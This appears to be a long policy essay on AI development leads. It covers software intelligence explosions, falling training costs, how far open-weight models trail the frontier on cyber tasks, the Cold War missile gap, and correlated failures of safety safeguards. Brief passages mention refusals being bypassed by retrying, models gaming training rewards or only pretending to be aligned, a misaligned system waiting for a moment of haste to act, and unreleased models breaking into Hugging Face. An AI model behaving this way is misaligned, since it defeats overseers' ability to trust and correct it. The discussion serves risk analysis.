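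In the meantime the gap might be vast. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites an estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute could take a developer from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts to 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast. Its authors stress that the calculations are very rough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expresses doubt that even a gap produced by an intelligence explosion would give one country a decisive advantage, and points out that developing AI at such speed makes a loss of control more likely.

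### Pausing late while a rival keeps going

A leader that pauses for too long falls much further behind if it does so late in the explosion. If the leader in the table stops at month 6 and waits eight months instead of six, the follower is 5 points ahead when the leader restarts. If the leader stops at month 15 and makes the same mistake, the follower is 26 points ahead and a month from the end of the scale.

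The AI Futures Project's advice to save the lead for late in an intelligence explosion carries a risk that a developer without rivals would not face. In Gan's scenario, capping the leader's monthly risk of catastrophe lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the leader has no rivals. With a follower racing behind it, the same cap raises the chance from 80% to 97%, because it mostly slows the leader near the end and lets the follower catch up when both have very dangerous systems. A year-long pause at the start, with safety research continuing, instead lowers the chance to 29%.

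These percentages depend on strong assumptions, including that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader and that the danger from both countries ends when either completes the scale. The comparison between early and late action is more useful than the numbers.

Growing compute can shorten a lead even if both sides pause capability research. In Gan's scenario, both countries pause but keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After one year of pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the capability gap has not changed. If the follower began with as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months at the start.

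Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the same concern about *AI 2040*, in which the two countries hold back software while compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks, and a gap that would once have taken six months to close would take about a week.

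The extra chips also help a leader that has waited too long. In Gan's scenario, a leader that pauses alone for three years loses first place but then has 64 times its original compute. It completes the whole scale in under four months and still finishes before the follower. The follower has nobody left to copy, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability. But until the leader overtakes it again, the follower has the stronger system and may use it.

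## Falling costs and the growing number of actors behind the leader

Gan's scenario has one follower chasing the leader. A real leader also has many smaller companies, governments and criminal groups trailing it, most of which have no hope of taking first place. Some of them can still do great harm, because a gang can break into a hospital's network with any AI system that is good enough for the task, even if it isn't the best.

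The lead over the nearest rival determines how long the leader can slow down and stay in front. But how long the public is safe from a particular dangerous capability depends on when many others can get it, which may happen while the leader is still well ahead.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few enormous data centres, but to stop novices from hacking the power grid, it has to watch more computers every year, because the same capability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land were enough.

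### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

Costs fall because developers find better training methods and chips do more work for the same money. Followers can save further by distilling a stronger model. If the cost falls by a factor of k each year, a capability that first cost C will cost C/k^t after t years. An actor with a budget of B can afford it once the cost has fallen to B, which takes

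t = ln(C/B) / ln(k) years.

Suppose the leader spends $1 billion training the first model that can break into well-defended networks on its own. A group with $10 million has to wait for the cost to fall a hundredfold. That takes about 4.2 years if costs fall threefold a year, and 2 years if they fall tenfold.

| Budget | Wait if costs fall 3-fold a year | 4-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
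| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 3 years |
| $100,000 | 8.4 years | 6.6 years | 4 years |

The wait is shorter if the group's budget grows. If the budget starts at $10 million, and each year it doubles while costs fall threefold, the wait is 2.6 years.

Most evidence on k for training is several years old. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year. Broader trends imply a similar k of about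 4.2, since AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years and better methods added a threefold gain each year.

Costs may be falling faster now that AI systems help with research. At the low end of Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, better methods arrive at twice the old pace. They would then cut costs ninefold a year instead of threefold, and k would be about 13. The group with $10 million would wait 1.8 years, but only if it learned the new methods, which Anthropic tries to keep secret.

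The formula also understates the difficulty for a small group, whose budget has to cover engineers and failed experiments as well as the final training run. For DeepSeek, the final run was a tiny part of the total cost.

### Why the leader can stay ahead as others catch up

Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a given level of performance the access effect, because it lets more actors reach that level. The same improvements let each actor get more for its money, which they call the performance effect. If k is 4, after a year a rival's $10 million buys what $40 million used to buy, and the leader's $1 billion buys what $4 billion did. The leader still spends a hundred times as much as the rival.

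Large investors therefore tend to discover each dangerous capability first. By the time a mid-sized company can build a model with that capability, the leader has a stronger model, possibly with new dangerous capabilities. Years later, an individual may be able to afford the original capability, and the mid-sized company may have reached the newer ones.

The biggest companies have also widened the gap by raising their spending faster than anyone else and sharing fewer of their methods than they used to. But the gap can close if performance reaches a ceiling. For example, computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves accuracy and latecomers can catch up.

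A leader that pauses training of stronger models gives up the performance effect, while the access effect continues for everyone else. Pilz and colleagues think a joint pause by frontier developers would probably work only while few actors have the dangerous capability. A long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even that might fail. If a leader correctly concluded that a model was uncontrollable and never used it, falling costs would eventually let someone else build a similar one.

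### Models that anyone can download

When a well-funded developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, other actors can get its capabilities in days instead of years, without paying to train a model themselves. Several of the Chinese companies closest to the American frontier release such models, so a capability can spread from the nearest rival to thousands of other actors at once.

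*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this delay on 3 December. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index combining several tests, and counted the days between them. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A ban on American open-weight models would therefore not have stopped this level of capability from spreading.

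Other estimates of the lag depend on what people test. Epoch AI combines many tests of general ability, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. For hacking, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry uses an Epoch AI index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

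| What the tests measure | Source | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
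| Hacking, autumn 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests make open-weight models look better than they are. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so defenders had less time by mid-2026. Barry's figure comes from a different method and a newer model, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the leader is further ahead than the measured lag. But hospitals and software companies can't use those extra months to prepare unless the leader tells them what is coming.

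Once people have a model's weights, their main cost is running it, and that can fall much faster than the cost of training. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models could solve every time. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar ability released five months earlier. That is a 45-fold drop. In another pair, released four months apart, the cost fell only from $15.17 to $6.12, which would amount to about a fifteenfold drop if it continued at the same rate for a year. These are list prices, which include different profit margins, and two pairs of models are too few to establish a yearly rate.

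An attacker who needs only a weaker model may save almost the entire cost of running a stronger one. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, V4-Pro did not get as far as Opus 4.5, but a run of the same length cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5.

### Attacks with cheap open-weight models in late 2026

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders a head start, which lasted about half a year. By the autumn, the Chinese company Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3, which Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers the first open-weight model to match Mythos's hacking ability.

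Lambert had argued that if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, attacks would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine". In October, vendors disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some people called the month "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from fixes that the developers had written but that had not yet reached users. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website, and Lambert notes that finding a flaw is only one step in causing harm.

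By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

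So far this fits Lambert's prediction of faster attacks better than the fear of a sudden disaster. But the NCSC did not say how many attacks relied on open-weight models. Resold access is a separate problem, since it can let criminals use even closed models.

Developers of open-weight models can do little to stop such misuse. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that the developer can't take back downloaded copies. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by trying again a few times.

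### Using the months to prepare society

If open-weight developers reach a dangerous capability six months after the leader, the leader can prevent misuse for at most six months, no matter how long it keeps its own model locked away. The benefit lasts longer only if people use those months to make the capability less harmful once open-weight models have it.

Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when the capability is widely available. A good forecast can therefore make the buffer longer than the open-weight lag. If companies and governments see a capability coming three months before the leader has it, and open-weight models follow six months after the leader, defenders have nine months to adapt.

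Toner gives examples of how to use the buffer but stresses that specialists should draw up the real list. To prepare for cyberattacks, governments could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack and help the operators of power grids and water systems improve their security. To protect against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society needs such measures alongside limits on what AI systems can do.

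Hendrycks and colleagues have more confidence than Toner in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner thinks that if governments tried to do this indefinitely, it would become more invasive and less effective as costs fall. But Toner supports delaying the spread of a capability by a year or two, because that lengthens the buffer. The two approaches therefore differ less in the short run, and both benefit if the leader has good security.

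Much of this preparation falls to governments, hospitals, utilities and software companies, so it can happen alongside alignment work without taking researchers away from it. But outsiders can begin only once they know what to prepare for, so a leader that hides its progress to protect its lead may waste part of the buffer.

Toner doubts that the buffer would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. Someone could also discover a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare. Toner's argument also concerns people who misuse AI, not AI systems that escape human control. Despite their long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, people have never lived with machines more capable than themselves.

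### Whether stronger systems can defend against weaker ones

Some people reply that a lead is itself a protection, because defenders can use the strongest model while attackers have only weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a frontier model that finds software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if the models were equally good, a company with far more chips could run many more copies for defence. Toner accepts that this can work in some cases but considers it only one part of using the buffer well.

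There is good evidence that AI can find flaws cheaply. The UK government used frontier models for a month to search for weaknesses in nine of its organisations, and the model use cost £13,000. It fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the weaknesses. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

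Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. The delay is dangerous because an attacker with a weaker model can learn about the flaw from the fix itself, as Epoch AI's Firefox test shows. A stronger model for defenders can temporarily increase the risk if it leads developers to publish fixes faster than users install them.

Martin reports that David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. An attacker can let an AI system fail a hundred times, but a hospital can't let one shut down the wrong machine. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a more encouraging case, in which Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that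 a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot.

A defensive advantage also shrinks if the leader pauses development. If open-weight models are four months behind and their developers keep up their pace, attackers could download a model as good as the leader's four months after the pause begins. To pause without losing this protection, the leader has to get its existing model to defenders quickly, and they have to act on what it finds.

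Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Even if it did, people would still have to test the cure, manufacture it and get it to patients in time.

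## Believed leads and real leads, from the missile gap to AI

A government or company deciding whether to slow down can only go by the lead it thinks it has, and it can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies expected that within a few years the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles that could reach the United States. Americans called their supposed disadvantage the missile gap, but in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four launchers for such missiles, and the United States was ahead.

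### How 500 bombers became 500 missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the Gaither committee, which President Dwight Eisenhower had asked to study defences against a Soviet attack, warned that a surprise attack might soon leave the United States unable to strike back in strength. That month, the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it hurried. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

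The agencies had almost no evidence for the figure of 500. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection by Bird and Bird, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that traces the figure to an earlier mistake. Air Force analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to hit a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 long-range bombers. They interpreted what little they knew about a Moscow aircraft factory to fit that number, and assumed that it built bombers in batches of ten. CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but never in 15 to 19. The factory was building batches of five, so it made only about half as many bombers as the Air Force thought.

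After Sputnik, analysts dropped the bomber forecast but applied its number to missiles. They also kept the assumption about what Soviet leaders wanted.

The declassified forecast of February 1960 was lower, but still far too high:

| Date | Soviet ICBM launchers, main forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
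| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

Most of the agencies agreed in 1960 that the Soviet Union had only about ten ICBMs ready. The gap was in their forecasts, which for years estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build rather than how many they probably would. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that people then compared this theoretical maximum with the number of missiles the United States planned to build. When the Defense Secretary announced in January 1960 that the forecasts would now give the probable number, senators demanded to know why he had changed the measure.

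### Who gained from the high numbers

The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for them. In August 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president, brought Thomas Lanphier to see the director of the CIA. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile. He insisted that the Soviet Union had tested many more ICBMs than the six the CIA had counted.

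The CIA investigated and found nothing to support this. But Lanphier had noticed a real contradiction between the number of tests and the forecast. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so a country that had carried out six was not about to deploy hundreds. Lanphier concluded that the count of tests was wrong, but the CIA slowly came to accept that the error was in the forecast.

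John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Day argues in *Of myths and missiles* that Kennedy had already heard lower figures from Eisenhower's officials but chose to believe the Air Force's. This contradicts the common story that Kennedy wasn't told until he took office.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also wanted Americans to believe the high numbers. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that the actual number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. At the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said that Khrushchev bluffed because he knew his country was behind and feared that the United States would take advantage of that. A Soviet spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs had access to the intelligence estimates, so Khrushchev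 could check how well the bluff was working.

The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they gained from low estimates of Soviet missile numbers. They expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, which was also too high but much closer than anyone else's forecast. Other analysts dismissed their forecast partly because of this obvious motive, though it was not evidence of whether the forecast was right.

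### What ended the missile gap

To disprove the missile gap, analysts had to show that the supposed Soviet missiles didn't exist, but foreigners could barely travel in the Soviet Union. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the Air Force could always say that the missiles were somewhere else. Eisenhower doubted the gap, but he couldn't explain why in public without revealing the flights, which ended in May 1960 when the Soviet Union shot down one of the planes.

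CIA analysts had some indirect evidence against a missile gap. They worked out that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and they saw no sign of such an effort. But this didn't settle the argument. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, said the missile gap was a hoax.

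The *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), a secret September assessment since published by the State Department, made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. Working from good photographs, the other agencies forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, almost two years ahead, and the actual number was 91.

The American build-up continued anyway. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. Kennedy's science adviser suggested roughly ten times as many, and the head of the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 of the new Minuteman missiles. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who had told reporters within weeks of taking office that he saw no gap, settled on 1,000. According to the Institute for Global Affairs' *Don't Mind the Missile Gap*, Kennedy went ahead with his planned build-up and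 justified it as a hedge.

There was some reason to hedge, because the Soviet force did grow. Another American intelligence estimate, published by the State Department, put it at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964. But some of that growth may have been a response to the American missiles. A false belief had helped to start the American programme, and correcting that belief did not stop the programme, which by then had support in Congress and the Air Force.

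### The German bomb that did not exist

Fear of a German atomic bomb drove many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one. Germany had given up in 1942 on building a bomb in time for the war, and British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany was doing no large-scale work on one. In November 1944 Alsos, an American scientific intelligence mission, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists had not even achieved a chain reaction.

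The first American test was eight months away. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944 because his reason for joining was gone, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Many never saw the Alsos evidence, and the United States was still at war with Japan. As with the missiles, the programme had other purposes by the time the rival turned out to be far behind.

### Why outsiders misjudge AI leads

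People outside an AI company usually see a model only when the company releases it, and some companies keep their models to themselves longer than others. This can hide a lead or create the appearance of one:

real lead = lag between releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that matches an American one released four months earlier. If the American company had its model for five months before releasing it, and the Chinese company waited one month, the real lead is eight months. If the American company waited one month and the Chinese company waited five, there is no lead.

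The American companies' holding times now matter a great deal. Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios, 24 November). Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed people who know about the companies' internal debates, and didn't say how many months ahead the models are. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

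Comparisons of released models therefore probably understate what American companies can do. Whether they also understate the American lead depends on what Chinese companies are holding back, which is much harder to find out. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead.

If American companies stopped releasing their strongest models, an option their staff are debating, the result could look like a new missile gap. In the example, the American company's real lead is eight months. If it starts holding its models for twelve months while the Chinese company still waits one, the Chinese model will come out three months before the American one. China will seem to have overtaken the United States, although the real American lead is still eight months.

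Test scores can mislead too. Open-weight models look several months closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones. According to Mills, more capable systems are better at gaming the rewards they get in training, so a high score may partly reflect cheating.

### Who gains from a close race in AI

An AI company likes to appear far ahead of its rivals to customers and investors, but it has reason to stress how close they are when it talks to a government that might regulate it. Arbel and Tokson collect examples of American politicians and lobbyists using the race with China to argue against slowing or regulating AI. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Advertisements for a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned against letting China get the upper hand. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that "the risks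 of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race can help create one. A single product can also help create one, as DeepSeek's R1 did in January 2025 when it quickly convinced many Americans that China had nearly caught up.

None of this shows how large the lead is. Anthropic and Nvidia both stand to gain from their views of Chinese progress, but that doesn't make either view wrong. The Army and Navy also stood to gain from their low estimates of Soviet missiles in 1960, and those estimates were closer to the truth than the Air Force's.

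### What each kind of mistake does to the safeguards

| | Leader thinks it is well ahead | Leader thinks a rival is close |
|---|---|---|
| It really is well ahead | All four safeguards can work, though the leader may neglect security or see no need for a deal | The leader rushes alignment work, refuses to pause and skimps on security. It may also accept worse terms than it could get |
| A rival really is close | The rival overtakes during a pause, before the alignment work is done. Slow security measures use up the small lead that exists, and the leader asks for too much in negotiations | The leader has little time for alignment work, little room to pause, strong reasons to skimp on security and little bargaining power |

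The United States in 1960 was well ahead and thought its rival was close. An AI company in that position wastes its lead. If it is eight months ahead but believes its lead is only two, it may allow itself one month of extra safety work when it had time for six. The company stays in front, so nothing reveals the mistake, and it may conclude that it was right to hurry.

A company that overestimates its lead can pause for too long and fall behind. If it believes it is eight months ahead but is really only two months ahead, and it pauses for six, its rival catches up after two months and is four months ahead by the time the company restarts. The company can limit the damage by pausing for a month at a time and checking its rival's progress, but only if it can see the rival's unreleased models.

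A leader that is unsure how far ahead it is will also use less of its lead. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be two months or eight months ahead. Its expected lead is five months, but if it pauses for that long, it has a 50% chance of losing first place, so a cautious leader will pause for less than two. Good evidence that the lead was eight months would give it about six more months to use, without anyone having to slow the rival down.

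Anthropic's promise to delay depends on clear evidence that no competitor is close. This means proving a negative, as American intelligence had to do when it took four years and a new kind of satellite to establish the absence of Soviet missiles.

The follower's beliefs also matter. A follower that overrates its chances will offer too little in negotiations, even if the leader has judged its own lead correctly. A follower that knows it is behind may hide its weakness, as Khrushchev did, and so frighten the leader into going faster.

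### Whether better measurement would calm a race

The satellite photographs removed the main reason for panic. Bird and Bird credit the revised estimate with giving the United States a sounder basis for deciding which weapons to buy, and with exposing Khrushchev's bluff as a crisis over Berlin neared its peak. In later decades, satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's launchers under arms-control treaties.

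But the new evidence put the follower in a worse position. In October 1961 American officials announced that the United States was well ahead. The Soviet Union had few ICBMs, but according to the September estimate it had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. In 1962 it shipped medium-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. Many historians think Khrushchev did this partly to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed.

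Beijing might react similarly if it learned that American companies' internal models were much stronger than it had thought. It could seek a deal, but it could also put more money into its own AI, try harder to steal the models or prepare to sabotage them. Washington might use a newly discovered lead for safety, or it might lose interest in an agreement. In formal models, too, knowledge of a rival's position makes some races safer and others more dangerous.

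It probably helps to separate how close a rival is from whether it is keeping to an agreed pace. A leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to hurry, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, proof that the rival has slowed down gives the leader a reason to slow down too. Outside evaluators could supply that proof without publishing a ranking, though they would have to leave out details that could help rivals catch up.

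### Where the Cold War comparison breaks down

Satellites can photograph missile launchers, so a missile lead is easier to check than an AI lead. A satellite can also find a large data centre, but its images don't show whether the computers inside are serving customers or training the strongest model in the world. Unlike a missile lead, an AI lead can also be lost through a single theft, because a rival that copies a model's weights can close the gap before the leader notices.

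Bluffing is harder in AI than it was for Khrushchev. Outsiders couldn't test his missiles, but anyone can try a model that a company has released, and experts can examine an open-weight model in detail. A developer can still inflate its model's scores by training it for well-known tests, or exaggerate the abilities of models it hasn't released. But hiding a strong model is much easier than faking one. Unless the leader stops releasing its best work, a follower that is stronger than it looks is therefore more likely than another that looks far stronger than it is.

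The exact size of a lead also matters less for nuclear weapons than for AI. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes a large body of research concluding that once a country is sure it can retaliate, more weapons don't make it more secure, though some strategists disagree. As the missile gap was collapsing, Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* similarly argued that such a gap was insignificant if there was no gap in deterrence. Nobody has identified a comparable point in AI beyond which being further behind stops mattering. Each extra month of lead might still allow useful alignment work or, as Aschenbrenner argued, provide a military advantage.

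Estimates of an AI lead also go out of date faster. The September 1961 forecast stayed accurate for nearly two years because the Soviet Union needed that long to build launch sites for its next missiles. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, a careful estimate of the lead may be wrong within a few months.

Kennedy defended his warnings about Soviet missiles by saying that in uncertain times "I want us to err on the side of security", which for him meant building more missiles. The extra missiles were expensive and may have provoked the Soviet Union, but they did not become harder to control as their designers improved them. A country that speeds up AI development as a precaution, because it wrongly believes it is losing the race, has less time to make its own systems safe.

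## How one shrinking lead weakens several safeguards at once

When a country has a rival close behind, all four of its safeguards are likely to be weak at the same time, not only its alignment work. Readers of a safety plan can easily miss this because each safeguard may look fairly reliable by itself.

### How often all four safeguards fail

Suppose each safeguard fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

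Now suppose the safeguards depend on the lead. With probability 0.8 the lead is long enough, and each safeguard fails only 5% of the time. With probability 0.2 the lead is too short, and each fails 80% of the time. Each safeguard still fails 20% of the time overall, because 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2. But the probability that all four fail together is now

0.8 × 0.05⁴ + 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.082.

That is 8.2%, about fifty times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the cases in which the lead is too short.

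| Safeguards that fail | If failures are independent | If all four depend on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 65% |
| One | 41% | 14% |
| Two | 15% | 4% |
| Three | 2.6% | 8.2% |
| Four | 0.16% | 8.2% |

The average number of safeguards that fail is 0.8 in both columns. A shared cause of failure makes it more likely that all four fail, but also more likely that none does. A plan that needs all four to work is therefore better off if they share a cause, while a plan that needs only one is much worse off. People usually list several safeguards in the hope that one will hold if the others fail, which is less likely when all of them depend on the lead.

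These probabilities are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If each safeguard failed only 50% of the time when the lead was short, and 12.5% of the time otherwise, all four would fail together in 1.3% of cases. That is still eight times the rate expected if the failures were independent.

A failure in one safeguard is evidence that the others may fail too. In the original example, an outsider who learns that a company's security has failed should raise the probability that its lead is too short from 20% to 80%, and the probability that its alignment work also fails from 20% to 65%.

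### What engineers found about backups that fail together

Engineers have studied such common-mode failures in software, where they had several teams write the same program independently, hoping that one version would cover for another's mistakes. As *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* explains, Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that these versions still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for every team. A short lead similarly makes every AI safeguard harder to maintain, even if different people are responsible for each one.

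In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the chance that two versions of a program fail on the same input is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that rate across inputs. In the example with the lead, the average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.09, so any two safeguards fail together 13% of the time, compared with 4% if their failures were independent.

Teams that use different methods are less likely to fail together. The AI equivalent would be safeguards that a short lead affects in different ways, such as security that a government requires and pays for.

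But measuring how closely safeguards are linked is hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that engineers cannot assume different versions of a program fail independently and have to assess the actual dependence, which is difficult. Engineers can at least run a program repeatedly and count its failures, but nobody will have such a record for the transition to superintelligence.

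*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to alignment techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated. The paper then compares seven real techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. One condition is that developers are unwilling or unable to bear the alignment tax.

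Only two of the techniques clearly depend on a developer accepting a high alignment tax. One is iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems. The other is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals. A developer with a short lead will probably avoid both and use methods with a lower tax, which train a model on feedback from people, other AI systems or a weaker supervisor. But those methods share five of the other weaknesses, including the possibility that a model only pretends to be aligned, so a short lead can leave a developer with several techniques that are all likely to fail for the same technical reason.

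At least one technique that needs few resources, representation engineering, has different weaknesses. It changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty, and Dung and Mai judge that it has only two of the seven weaknesses. They describe their analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain.

Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques that don't fail at the same time as others, even if they are less reliable. In the example with four safeguards, adding a fifth that depends on the lead in the same way would reduce the chance that all the safeguards fail from 8.2% to 6.6%. Adding one that fails half the time, whatever the lead, would reduce it to 4.1%.

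*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's April 2025 safety plan depends, including that AI improves without large jumps and that there is enough time to respond once dangerous capabilities appear. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight held. It argues that a better plan would include measures that rest on different conditions, so that some would still work if one condition failed. A plan with four safeguards that all need a long lead lacks this protection, because all four would fail if the lead were lost.

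*Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor like safety lack* includes an objection to borrowing such methods from engineering. The objection is that an intelligent adversary could cause failures to coincide when they normally wouldn't, so studying their usual correlation would be useless. A spy agency could wait to steal a model until the leader was in its greatest hurry, and a misaligned AI system could wait for the same moment to act. This is a good reason to think that estimates based on ordinary accidents are too low, but a weaker reason to ignore shared causes, because an adversary would also look for a single weakness that affects every safeguard.

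### Spending the same months twice

A lead that is long enough for any one safeguard may be too short for all four. A plan that sets aside six months for alignment, another six for security and another six for negotiation needs an eighteen-month lead, so it will fall short if the leader is only six months ahead.

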